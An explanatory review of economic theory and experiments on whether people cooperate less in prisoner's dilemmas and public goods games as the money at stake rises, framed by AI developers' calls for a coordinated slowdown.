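# Cooperation in Social Dilemmas at Very High Stakes

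## Social dilemmas and what "high stakes" means

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by defecting but all are better off if all cooperate. Two fishing fleets that work the same waters can face this problem. Each earns more by catching all it can, whatever the other does, yet both would earn more over the years if both held back. For decades, economists and psychologists have tested small versions of this problem on volunteers, usually strangers who play anonymously for cash. Many cooperate even though defecting would pay them more. But the sums are nearly always modest. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) points out that even the generous laboratory experiments stop at a few hundred dollars. These experiments leave open whether people who cooperate for small sums would also cooperate for a fortune.

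Whether people cooperate at very high stakes bears on what AI companies will do. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said that AI development needs to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the industry's proposals depend on rivals acting together, and that competition and profit stand in the way. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) could gain billions by continuing while the others waited.

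### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest social dilemma has two players. Each chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing what the other has chosen, and four letters stand for the possible payoffs. T is what a player gets for defecting on a cooperator, R is what each gets if both cooperate, P is what each gets if both defect, and S is what a player gets for cooperating with a defector. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, in dollars, the game looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

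| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets $5 by defecting and $3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting pays more in both cases, and the column player faces the same choice, so two players who care only about their own money end up with $1 each when they could have had $3 each by cooperating.

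Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce this trap. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) adds a second condition, from Rapoport and Chammah (1965), that 2R must exceed T + S, so that mutual cooperation produces the largest total. Here it does, by $6 to $5. The paper also distinguishes three gaps between the payoffs: the temptation to exploit a cooperator (T − R, here $2), the risk that a cooperator runs (P − S, $1), and the efficiency gain from cooperating together (R − P, $2). A purely selfish player can ignore the size of these gaps, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does. But people do sometimes cooperate, so they must be weighing something besides their own payoff, and for them the size of each gap may matter a good deal.

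In a one-shot game, two people play each other only once, so neither can reward or punish the other in a later round. In a repeated game, even a selfish player may cooperate for a while to keep the other player cooperating, and an experimenter cannot easily tell this from goodwill. Most research on how payoffs affect cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma has nevertheless used repeated games, as Gächter and colleagues note, and few experiments have varied the payoffs of one-shot games in a controlled way.

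The British television show *Golden Balls* ends with a slightly different game, in which two contestants each choose "split" or "steal". If both split, they halve the jackpot. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, both get nothing. For a jackpot J, T = J, R = J/2, and P and S are both zero. This is a weak prisoner's dilemma because defecting never pays less than cooperating but does not always pay more.

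The change removes one of the two selfish reasons to defect. A contestant who feels sure that the other will steal loses no money by splitting, and van den Assem and colleagues suggest that such a contestant might split to look nice on air. This game also differs from the standard laboratory game because T + S equals 2R, so stealing alone moves money from one contestant to the other, and the total shrinks only if both steal. Cooperation rates from television and from the laboratory game are therefore not directly comparable, even apart from any effect of the cameras.

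### The public goods game

With more than two players, experimenters usually turn to the public goods game. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much of it to keep and how much to put in a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally among all members, including those who put in nothing. Kocher, Martinsson and Visser (2006), in *Does stake size matter for cooperation and punishment?*, write the payoff of member *i* in the standard linear form:

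πᵢ = E − cᵢ + γC

E is the endowment, cᵢ is what member *i* contributes, and C is the sum of all contributions. The marginal per capita return, γ, is what each group member receives for every unit that anyone contributes. The game is a social dilemma when γ is below 1 but γ times the number of players is above 1. Contributing then lowers the contributor's own payoff but raises the group's total.

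Kocher and his co-authors used four players, an endowment of 20 and a γ of 0.5. A player who puts 1 unit in the pot gets 0.5 back, while the four players together receive 2. If all four keep everything, each ends with 20. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 and each ends with 40. If one keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, the pot holds 60 and pays 30 to each player, so the free rider ends with 50 and the contributors with 30. A player who contributes everything alone ends with 10. The payoffs of 50, 40, 20 and 10 are in the same order as T, R, P and S.

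The group game differs from the two-player game in two ways. Members can contribute any amount from nothing to their whole endowment, so researchers report how much people cooperate as well as whether they do. And a member who withholds money to punish a free rider hurts the other contributors just as much.

### Conditional cooperation

Many people in these games are willing to cooperate if others do, or if they expect others to. Economists call this conditional cooperation. It is hard to detect in ordinary play, because someone who contributes nothing may be selfish, or may be willing to contribute but expect little from the other three.

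Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, separated people's willingness to contribute from their expectations about what others would contribute. They used the four-person game above, with a γ of 0.4 instead of 0.5. Each participant made two decisions. One was an ordinary contribution out of 20 tokens. The other was a 21-row table in which the participant wrote how much to give for each average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A four-sided die then picked one person per group whose table would count, and the other three's ordinary contributions counted. Any row of the table could therefore cost the participant real money.

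In the paper's example, three players contribute 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth player's table has a 5 in the row for 6. The pot then holds 23 tokens and pays each player 9.2, which leaves the fourth player with 24.2. A zero in that row would have left the fourth player with 27.2. Since a zero pays the most in every row, a selfish participant who understands the game should write 21 zeros.

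Of the 44 Zurich students who took part, 13 did that. Another 22, half of the total, gave more as the others gave more. Six raised their contributions with the others' up to about 10 tokens and then reduced them, and three fitted none of these patterns. The students knew they would play only once, so reputation cannot explain the result. Their pay averaged about $21, which the authors considered "a relatively high stake level".

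Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others' contributions exactly, and the group as a whole wrote down more than an exact match in only 11.9% of rows. Fischbacher and colleagues called this tendency to give less than others a self-serving bias and used it to explain why contributions usually decay when a group plays many rounds. If most people give slightly less than the average they have just seen, and some give nothing, the average falls every round even if nobody becomes greedier.

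The finding has held up well. *Conditional Cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and again found that conditional cooperation was the predominant pattern, free riding was frequent, and people who gave regardless of what others did were very rare. The mix can vary by place. FORRT's replication catalogue entry *Are people conditionally cooperative?* lists a 2009 study by Herrmann and Thöni in Russia, which found a share of conditional cooperators close to the Swiss one but different proportions of the other types.

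It is less clear what the tables measure. Ferraro and Vossler in 2010, and Burton-Chellew and colleagues in 2016, had people play the same game against computers, so that no other person could benefit from a contribution. About half still came out as conditional cooperators, which suggests confusion more than kindness. The Zurich students had all answered ten control questions about the payoffs correctly, so they probably did not grossly misunderstand the game, though someone can work out a payoff correctly and still not see that contributing zero always pays best. This doubt matters particularly for large sums, because if some of the cooperation seen at low stakes is a mistake, people may make it less often when it is expensive. Cooperation would then fall for a reason that has little to do with temptation.

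It is also unclear how far "conditional cooperator" describes a person rather than a person's response to one set of payoffs. In *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022) recruited 138 US residents online and asked how they would respond to another player's cooperation or defection in eight prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Only 26% gave the same answers in all eight, split evenly between consistent free riders and consistent conditional cooperators. Some of the switching is presumably noise, but not all of it, because people were less likely to reciprocate cooperation when they stood to gain more by defecting.

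### Three meanings of "higher stakes"

An experimenter can raise the stakes of a game in three ways, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

The most obvious way to raise the stakes is to multiply every payoff by the same number, which changes the absolute stakes but not the proportions. Multiplying the matrix above by 1,000 gives payoffs of $5,000, $3,000, $1,000 and nothing, but defecting on a cooperator still pays 67% more than cooperating. Similarly, in *Golden Balls*, stealing from a splitter always pays exactly double what splitting does, whether the jackpot is a few dollars or about $175,000.

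An experimenter can instead change the proportions between payoffs. Relative temptation is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, measured against the other payoffs of the same game. In the eight games of the 2022 experiment, R was always 500, while T was 600 in four games and 800 in the other four, so defecting on a cooperator paid either 20% or 60% more than cooperating. In their 2024 paper, Gächter and colleagues divide the gain by T instead of R, but multiplying every payoff by the same number changes neither ratio. A game for pennies can have a very high relative temptation, while a game that pays $3.1 million for defecting on a cooperator and $3 million for mutual cooperation has a low one, even though the defector gains an extra $100,000.

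Ratios like these do change when the experimenter adds the same amount to every payoff. If both players in the matrix also get $10 for turning up, a defector who exploits a cooperator goes home with $15 instead of $13, which is only 15% more. Whether people count the $10 is a psychological question, and so is whether they count the money they already have in the bank.

The third meaning of high stakes is a sum that is large relative to a player's income or wealth. Kocher and colleagues ran their public goods game with 120 high school students in Cape Town and exchanged each token for 1.5 rand in one group and 7.5 rand in the other. Students in the second group earned 339 rand on average, about $56 at the time, for slightly more than two hours. Casual, unskilled workers in South Africa then earned between 5 and 25 rand an hour, so the students' average earnings equaled 14 to 68 hours of such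 work. Few adults in Zurich would have had to work that long to earn $56. Similarly, a billion dollars may determine whether one company survives but be only a week's revenue for another.

Researchers with limited budgets have often gone to low-income countries for this reason. Van den Assem and colleagues see two drawbacks. First, culture shapes how people treat one another in these games, so a difference between Cape Town and Zurich may have nothing to do with money. Second, even in poorer countries the sums rarely exceed a few months' wages. Kocher and his co-authors avoided the first problem by comparing the two stake sizes in groups from the same school.

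They used a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one stake size and the experimenter compares groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees several stake sizes and the experimenter compares each person's choices across them. A within-subjects design needs fewer people and cancels out stable differences between them, but it draws attention to the amounts. Participants who notice that only the payoffs change from one game to the next may conclude that they are supposed to react. Gächter and colleagues had some people play all eight of their games and others play just one, and a higher temptation significantly reduced cooperation only among those who played all eight.

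## What theory predicts when every payoff is multiplied

A purely selfish player defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma whether the payoffs are a few dollars or millions. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so defecting still pays more whatever the other player does. Risk aversion doesn't change this player's choice, because a risk-averse person values each additional dollar less but still prefers more money to less.

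Some people cooperate because they care about something besides their own payoff. Their behavior at high stakes depends on how fast that other concern grows as the payoffs grow. If it grows in proportion to the money, multiplying every payoff doesn't change their behavior. If it grows more slowly, large sums outweigh it and they cooperate less. If it grows faster, they cooperate more. Economists have built models with each of these properties, mostly for reasons that had little to do with high stakes.

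### Inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes enough to give up money to avoid them. In a two-player game, player *i* receives xᵢ, the other player receives xⱼ, and player *i*'s utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α·max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β·max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here α measures how much player *i* minds being behind and β how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β lies between 0 and 1 and is no larger than α, since most people mind being behind more than being ahead. A player who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player.

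Suppose two such people play split or steal for a prize x. If both split, each has a utility of x/2. A player who steals from a splitter gets x but dislikes being ahead by x, which leaves x − βx. A player who splits and meets a stealer has −αx, and if both steal, each has zero. A player who thinks the other will steal with probability p does better by splitting if

(1 − p)·x/2 − p·αx > (1 − p)·(x − βx)

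Dividing both sides by (1 − p)x and rearranging gives

β − α·p/(1 − p) > 1/2

The condition for splitting doesn't depend on the size of the prize, so someone who would split $200 would also split $2 million, given the same expectations about the other player. But they must be confident that the other player will split. With a β of 0.6 and an α of 1, a player splits only if the chance of meeting a stealer is below 1 in 11.

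The same thing happens in the standard matrix with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player who is sure that the other will cooperate also cooperates if β exceeds (T − R)/(T − S), which is 0.4. Multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change this ratio, but raising T alone increases it. Inequity aversion therefore predicts that people respond to relative temptation and ignore absolute stakes.

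In the public goods game, a player contributes nothing if β plus the marginal per capita return is below 1. To fit the results of bargaining experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assume that 40% of people have a β of 0.6 and the rest have 0.25 or zero. With four players and a return of 0.5, a single player with a low β is enough to rule out any contributions in equilibrium, because the others would dislike being exploited too much to contribute. The chance that four random people all have a β of 0.6 is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, so almost every group should contribute nothing, whether each member starts with $20 or $20 million. This prediction is somewhat too pessimistic, since only 73% of participants gave nothing in the final round across the 12 sets of experimental results that Fehr and Schmidt compiled. The model could still be right that the number of people who cooperate does not depend on the scale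 of the payoffs.

It is hard to judge from the model itself whether it is right about scale. The prize cancels because utility is linear in money and in inequality. Fehr and Schmidt assumed this for simplicity and conceded that it might not be fully realistic. In experiments where one person divides a sum with another, they also saw signs that a fair number of people have a nonlinear dislike of being ahead. If someone feels only twice as bad about being $1 million ahead as about being $1,000 ahead, the prize no longer cancels, and a large prize will tempt that person more.

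### A fixed cost of guilt

The American game show *Friend or Foe* used the same payoffs as *Golden Balls*, with "friend" for split and "foe" for steal. Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White (2004), in *Friend or Foe?*, modeled its contestants by adding two feelings to the money. G is the guilt or shame of defecting on someone who cooperated. S is the dismay of being exploited, and should not be confused with the payoff S in the prisoner's dilemma. A player's payoffs, with both feelings expressed in dollars, are then:

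| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | x/2 | −S |
| **Defect** | x − G | 0 |

If the other player defects with probability p, cooperating is worth (1 − p)·x/2 − p·S on average, and defecting is worth (1 − p)·(x − G). Cooperating is better if

G − S·p/(1 − p) > x/2

The right-hand side is the money that a player gives up by sharing with a cooperator. A player with a G of $2,000 and an S of $500 cooperates for any prize below $3,000 if the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If the chance of defection is 20%, the limit rises to $3,750. At 80%, the dismay term equals the guilt term, so the player defects whatever the prize.

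Replacing G with βx and S with αx turns this condition into the one for inequity aversion, so in this game the two theories differ only in whether the feelings grow with the prize.

If G is fixed, a player defects whenever the prize exceeds 2G, even against someone who is certain to cooperate. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues call a player a conditional cooperator if G exceeds x/2, so the same person can be a conditional cooperator at $1,000 and a certain defector at $10,000. Since guilt varies from person to person, the cooperation rate should fall gradually as the prize rises. It may fall faster than guilt alone would imply, because players who expect a large prize to tempt others will set p higher and become warier of cooperating. A player's threshold can still be high. A contestant who cooperated for $2,700, roughly the median prize among those who cooperated, must have had a G above $1,350.

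A completely fixed G seems unlikely. Most people would presumably feel worse about taking $50,000 from a stranger than about taking $5. But they might not feel 10,000 times worse, and anything less than that makes the larger sum more tempting.

### Returning kindness

Guilt and inequity aversion concern what a player ends up with or has done. *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) starts from a different motive, people's desire to help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind. Rabin measures kindness by comparing what one player gives another with what the giver could have given.

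In Rabin's prisoner's dilemma, T = 6X, R = 4X, P = X and S = 0, where X sets the scale. If each player expects the other to cooperate, each can give the other 4X by cooperating or nothing by defecting, and Rabin treats the midpoint, 2X, as the fair amount. Kindness is the amount given minus the fair amount, divided by the range of possible amounts. This is (4X − 2X)/4X, or 1/2, for cooperating and (0 − 2X)/4X, or −1/2, for defecting. X cancels, so in this model giving someone $4 million instead of nothing is as kind as giving them $4 instead of nothing.

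A player's utility is the money plus a fairness term, which is the other player's kindness multiplied by one plus the player's own kindness. The two choices are then worth:

- Cooperating: 4X + ½·(1 + ½) = 4X + 0.75
- Defecting: 6X + ½·(1 − ½) = 6X + 0.25

Cooperating adds half a unit of fairness at any scale, but defecting earns an extra 2X in money, so cooperation can survive only if X is below 1/4. Even then it is not certain, because two players who expect each other to defect will both defect at any scale. Rabin proves more generally that once payoffs are large enough, the only outcomes left are Nash equilibria, in which neither player could gain money by changing their own choice alone. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

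This prediction is close to an assumption. Rabin assumed that people sacrifice less for fairness as the sacrifice becomes more expensive, called this intuitive, and cited one experimental paper from 1970 that partially confirmed it. Rabin also borrowed an example from Dawes and Thaler, in which farmers around Ithaca, New York, leave vegetables on a roadside table with a cash box and trust passers-by to pay. But the farmers fasten the box to the table, and its slot is too narrow for anyone to take money out.

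The model also does not specify how much money fairness is worth, so it does not determine whether X reaches 1/4 at $10 or at $10 million. Rabin acknowledged that fairness might still matter at large stakes, since anecdotes suggest that people do give up substantial amounts to reward kindness or punish unkindness.

A small change to the model reverses the prediction. In *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004) kept Rabin's idea but measured kindness in money, so giving someone $4 million is a million times as kind as giving them $4. Their fairness term multiplies one player's kindness by the other's, and then by Y, which measures how much the player cares about reciprocity. In the matrix above, cooperating now has a kindness of 2X and defecting has a kindness of −2X. If both players expect cooperation, cooperating is worth 4X + 4YX² and defecting is worth 6X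 − 4YX², so cooperating is better if X exceeds 1/(4Y). If Y is 1, the cutoff is again 1/4, but cooperation is now possible only above it.

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger also analyze a version in which one player moves first and the other replies. A second player with a Y above 1 always returns cooperation, and one with a Y below 0.5 never does. Multiplying every payoff by ten would divide both cutoffs by ten, so a second player who defects for small sums might cooperate for large ones.

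They measured kindness in money because Rabin's method of dividing by the range would have left some multi-stage games without any equilibrium, not because they had high stakes in mind. Taken literally, their formula implies that anyone who cares about reciprocity at all will return cooperation once the sum is big enough, which is hard to believe. Rabin's formula, in which a gift of millions is no kinder than a gift of a few dollars, is also hard to believe. The truth may well lie between the two, which leaves open whether cooperation rises, falls or stays the same as the stakes grow.

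### When each further dollar matters less

The calculations so far treat every dollar as equally valuable. This is doubtful for very large sums, since a second million changes most people's lives less than the first. A risk-averse player with a fixed sense of guilt might therefore keep cooperating when the prize for defecting is larger than the guilt condition implies.

A common assumption is that satisfaction follows the logarithm of total wealth. A player who has $50,000 and is sure that the other player will split then gains ln[(50,000 + x)/(50,000 + x/2)] by stealing a prize of x dollars instead of splitting it. The gain is about 0.01 for a prize of $1,000 and 0.41 for $100,000, roughly 41 times as large. Raising the prize another hundredfold, to $10 million, increases the gain only to 0.69, and it can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. Cooperation should therefore fall as prizes grow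 from small to life-changing, then level off. If satisfaction instead has a ceiling, the temptation to steal eventually shrinks, because half of an enormous prize already brings a player close to it.

Risk aversion can also work against cooperation. In the standard matrix, the risk P − S grows faster than the temptation T − R for a risk-averse player as the stakes rise. For the same person with $50,000, the temptation matters about twice as much as the risk if the payoffs are in dollars. If they are in millions of dollars, the risk matters about six times as much as the temptation, because the risk is then the difference between an extra million and nothing. Risk aversion therefore favors cooperation among players who trust each other and defection among those who do not. The game shows do not include this risk.

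Experiments on risk attitudes do not settle which effect is stronger. Gächter and colleagues describe studies by Au and colleagues (2012) and Ng and Au (2016) in which risk-averse participants cooperated more in less risky games and risk-seeking participants cooperated more in riskier ones. But the measure of riskiness in those studies also changes with temptation and efficiency, so it is unclear whether riskiness itself caused these differences. The measure is also a ratio that stays the same when every payoff is multiplied by the same number, so it is little use for predicting the effect of absolute stakes.

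### Repeated games

Companies and governments usually deal with each other more than once. The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar in the next round is worth to them today. It lies between 0 and 1, and is lower when players are impatient or the game may end soon.

Suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. A player who always cooperates earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

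δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

For the standard matrix, the minimum discount factor is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If every payoff is 1,000 times larger in every round, it is $2,000/$4,000, which is still 0.5, because the gain from defecting and the loss from retaliation grow by the same factor. Split or steal, played repeatedly for the same prize, also has a minimum of 0.5. A δ above the minimum makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two players who expect each other to defect forever have no reason to cooperate.

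### One very large round

The result changes if only the current round's payoffs are multiplied by k and later rounds are normal. Defecting on a cooperator then gains k(T − R), or 2k, but retaliation lowers the defector's payoff by R − P, or 2, in each later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, those losses add up to 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …), or 18, so cooperation in the current round fails once k exceeds 9. For more patient players with a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 99.

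This need not destroy cooperation in the other rounds. Players who see the large round coming could treat it as an exception, both defect in it, and then cooperate again. A player who defected in the round just before it would gain 2 and lose 16.2 later, so the threat of retaliation would still deter defection there. But both players would lose the benefit of cooperating in the round where it was worth most. The calculation also assumes that the players will still need each other afterwards. If the winner of the large round can ignore the loser from then on, retaliation will not hurt the winner, and selfish players will defect even if k is 1.

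Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, applied this reasoning to firms that keep prices high without a formal agreement. The 1984 working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, gives a simple case with N identical firms and constant unit costs. If all the firms charge the collusive price, each earns a profit of Π. A firm that cuts its price slightly takes the whole market and earns almost NΠ, so it gains about (N − 1)Π by cheating. The others then drop their prices to cost forever, and the cheater loses future profits worth K today. Collusion holds as long as (N − 1)Π is no larger than K.

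A boom raises Π but not K, because K depends on average demand in the future. Suppose there are three firms and K is $40 million. In a normal year each firm earns $15 million and could gain $30 million by cheating, so nobody cheats. In a boom each firm could earn $25 million at the most profitable price, but cheating would then gain $50 million, which is more than K. The firms can prevent cheating by lowering their prices until each earns only $20 million, which reduces the gain from cheating to $40 million, the same as K.

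The "price war" in this model is therefore a coordinated price cut in which no firm cheats. Firms can coordinate this way because they can choose any price. Rotemberg and Saloner also consider firms that, like players in a prisoner's dilemma, have only two options: the monopoly price and the competitive price. For those firms, collusion stops completely when demand is high enough.

The prediction assumes that a boom this year reveals nothing about next year. If firms expect the boom to last, K rises too, and they have more to lose by cheating. The evidence is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner found support for the prediction in the behavior of American railroads in the 1880s, carmakers in the 1950s and cement producers. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions across a range of manufacturing industries, although prices in high-margin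 industries tended to move against the business cycle, as the model predicts.

Splitting one large round into many small ones may help sustain cooperation. *Fairness in Repeated Games* applies Rabin's idea of fairness to a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, where selfish players would defect from the start. Players who care about fairness can cooperate in every round, however large the total, as long as the stakes in each round are small. In this model, the size of the largest single decision endangers cooperation, so a billion dollars in small installments is safer than a few thousand at once.

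The predictions below assume that players' expectations of one another stay the same as the stakes rise.

| Theory | What happens to cooperation as every payoff is multiplied |
|---|---|
| Pure self-interest, one-shot game | None at any scale |
| Inequity aversion, linear in money | No change |
| Fixed guilt | Falls, eventually to zero |
| Fixed guilt, satisfaction follows the logarithm of wealth | Falls, then levels off in split or steal |
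| Reciprocity, kindness measured as a share of the possible range | Possible at small stakes, impossible at large ones |
| Reciprocity, kindness measured in money | Impossible at small stakes, possible at large ones |
| Repeated game, every round larger | No change |
| Repeated game, one round larger | Fails in that round above a limit (9 times the usual size in the example) |
| Colluding firms in a boom | Continues, at lower prices |

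## Laboratory prisoner's dilemmas that vary the amount of money

Psychologists were varying the stakes of the prisoner's dilemma in the 1960s. *Homo-Silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2024) reports that Aranoff and Tedeschi (1968) tested 216 people and found more defection at larger stakes. Few later experiments followed up on this finding.

Many early experimenters used points or tokens instead of money, so people may have been more generous than they would have been with real money. *Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) found no association between payment and cooperation across six decades of prisoner's dilemma and public goods experiments. The paper compared 2,340 average cooperation rates, from 229,528 participants, and analyzed 909 comparisons in which experimenters had changed a feature of the game within one study. Communication between the players, and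 rewards or punishments for what they did, raised cooperation most.

This is some evidence against the idea that people cooperate in experiments only because nothing is at stake. If that were the reason, even a few dollars should have reduced cooperation. But laboratory payments are small, and raising the stakes from nothing to $10 may have a very different effect from raising them from $10 to $10,000.

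### When the other player has already cooperated

If cooperation falls at larger stakes in a simultaneous game, the players may have become greedier, or only more suspicious of each other. A sequential prisoner's dilemma separates these explanations because the second player sees the first player's choice before replying. A second mover who has seen the first cooperate doesn't have to guess and can't be exploited. The reply is therefore a direct measure of conditional cooperation, meaning whether that person will return cooperation when it requires giving up a given amount of money.

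Clark and Sefton (2001), in *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran this game in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants played ten times, never met the same partner twice, and learned the result after each game. The first mover's choice affected cooperation more than any other factor in the experiment. Cooperation declined with repetition, and second movers reciprocated less often when doing so cost them more money.

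*Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When It Is Cheap* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2016) summarizes this as a result about larger stakes, saying that they had no significant effect on first movers but made second movers return cooperation less often. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022), which Sefton co-wrote, reports more specifically that the rate of conditional cooperation fell when T alone doubled. Doubling only T raises relative temptation as well as the amount of money.

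In the matrix with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, doubling the temptation payoff T alone raises the gain from defecting on a cooperator from 67% to 233% of the payoff from mutual cooperation. The β that an inequity-averse second mover needs in order to return cooperation rises from 0.4 to 0.7. A theory in which absolute stakes don't matter therefore predicts the decline that Clark and Sefton found.

Doubling T also meant that mutual cooperation no longer produced the largest total, as Gächter and colleagues point out. In the matrix above, a defector and an exploited cooperator would then get $10 between them, compared with $6 for two cooperators. Some second movers may have defected partly because it created more money overall. The experiment is good evidence that people are less willing to repay cooperation when doing so costs them more, but weak evidence about what happens when every payoff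 grows together.

### Trust at high pay

The centipede game extends the sequential dilemma over several turns. In a simple version, the first player can stop the game and take $4, leaving the other with $1, or pass. Each pass doubles both amounts and gives the other player the same choice. After three passes, the second player can stop and take $32, leaving $8 for the first. Both players then get more than if the first player had stopped on the first turn.

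If both players are selfish and reason backward, the first player ends the game on the first move. The second player would end it at the last opportunity, leaving the first player $8, so the first player does better by ending it one turn earlier and taking $16. The second player, foreseeing this, would end it a turn before that, and so on back to the first move. The argument is the same if the amounts are in thousands of dollars.

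Parco, Rapoport and Stein (2002), in *Effects of Financial Incentives on the Breakdown of Mutual Trust*, concluded that the amount of money can make a considerable difference when cooperation depends on mutual trust. In their earlier research, groups of three had played a centipede game repeatedly for unusually high stakes, with new partners each time, and their behavior had moved close to the prediction for selfish players. When the researchers reduced the stakes, the pattern of play was very different.

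This result concerns the size of the stakes, whereas Clark and Sefton's concerned a doubled temptation payoff. But it doesn't show that large sums made the players less willing to cooperate with someone they trusted. A player in a centipede game has to trust people who have not yet moved, and may end the game early out of suspicion alone. These players also had many rounds to learn from, unlike people who face a huge decision only once. Higher pay may have given them more reason to work out the backward induction argument, or made each disappointment more expensive, so that they learned faster to stop.

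*Cooperation and Trust in Japanese and British Samples* suggests that when players lack full information about a centipede game, those who expect lower stakes may cooperate more.

### The same people at three stakes

Yamagishi and colleagues tested whether the same person cooperates less as the stakes rise. They recruited 479 non-students aged 20 to 59 living in and around a Tokyo suburb. In each game, a participant received 300, 800 or 1,500 yen (about $2.50, $6.70 or $12.50) and either kept it or gave it to a partner, who received double.

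A player who started with X ended with 3X after keeping it while the partner gave (T), 2X if both gave (R), X if both kept (P), and nothing after giving while the partner kept (S). At the highest stake, X was 1,500 yen, so these payoffs were 4,500, 3,000, 1,500 and 0 yen. Giving cost a player X whatever the partner did, and the payoffs were in the same proportions at all three stakes.

Everyone played nine games, each with a different partner. They played a simultaneous game at all three stakes, then a sequential game as first mover at all three, then as second mover at all three. Second movers decided in advance how they would respond to a partner who gave and to one who kept.

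Cooperation fell at each step, from 300 to 800 yen and from 800 to 1,500, in all three roles. Only the reply to a first mover who had defected was different, because nearly everyone defected in return at any stake. At the lowest stake, most of the people who defected for 1,500 yen were cooperators:

| Role | Cooperated at 300 yen | Cooperated at 300 yen, among those who defected at 1,500 yen |
|---|---|---|
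| Simultaneous player | 84.6% | 74.6% |
| First mover | 90.8% | 83.6% |
| Second mover, after cooperation | 81.8% | 59.9% |

The two columns together imply that at the highest stake, 1,500 yen, at least 39% of people still cooperated in simultaneous play, at least 44% cooperated as first movers, and at least 55% cooperated as second movers when the first mover had cooperated.

Linear inequity aversion doesn't predict this decline, but a theory in which guilt outweighs a fixed amount of money does. Under that theory, if someone would give up 300 yen to return cooperation but not 1,500, their guilt is worth between $2.50 and $12.50. But contestants who cooperated for the typical prize on *Friend or Foe* gave up more than $1,000. Cameras may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. How strongly guilt restrains people seems to depend on what they compare the money with.

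One weakness of the design, which the researchers acknowledge, is that everyone played the stakes in the same order, rising from 300 to 1,500 yen in each role, and took the roles in a fixed order too. Clark and Sefton had found that cooperation declines with repetition, which would look like an effect of stakes here. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation recovered whenever a new role began at 300 yen. The cooperation rate in the fourth game was 90.8%, higher than in the first.

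A second experiment avoided this problem. Yamagishi and colleagues had 162 Japanese college students play 30 simultaneous-move games, ten each at 100, 200 and 400 yen, in random order. The students had a new partner each time and received no results between games. They also cooperated much less as the stakes rose, even though the largest sum was worth only about $3.30.

The students in the second experiment cooperated 45% of the time overall. In the first experiment, the 48 people aged 20 to 24 cooperated 47% of the time in the simultaneous games. The average stake was 867 yen in the first experiment and 233 yen in the second, so young people cooperated about as often when the stakes were almost four times larger. The group of 48 is small, and the two samples differed in other ways. But together the experiments suggest that people responded much more to a stake's size relative to the others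 they had seen than to the amount itself.

### Moral bargains or testing the waters

Seeing several stakes could lower cooperation at the large ones or raise it at the small ones. To find out which, Yamagishi and colleagues studied 434 of the Tokyo-area residents in a game where they saw only one stake. Each received 1,000 yen and could give any part of it, in steps of 100 yen, to a partner, who received double the amount given. On average they gave 31.9%. Cooperation in the earlier simultaneous games had been much higher at 300 and 800 yen, and fairly close to that level at 1,500. The researchers concluded that seeing several stakes had raised cooperation at the small stakes and had not lowered it at the large ones.

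Of the 151 people who gave nothing in the single game, 71.5% had cooperated for 300 yen in the simultaneous games, 49.0% for 800 yen and 24.5% for 1,500 yen. Among the 40 people who gave everything, the rates were 90.0%, 90.0% and 82.5%. A small group of committed cooperators therefore hardly reacted to the stakes, while people who looked selfish in a single decision were often generous when they could choose which games to cooperate in.

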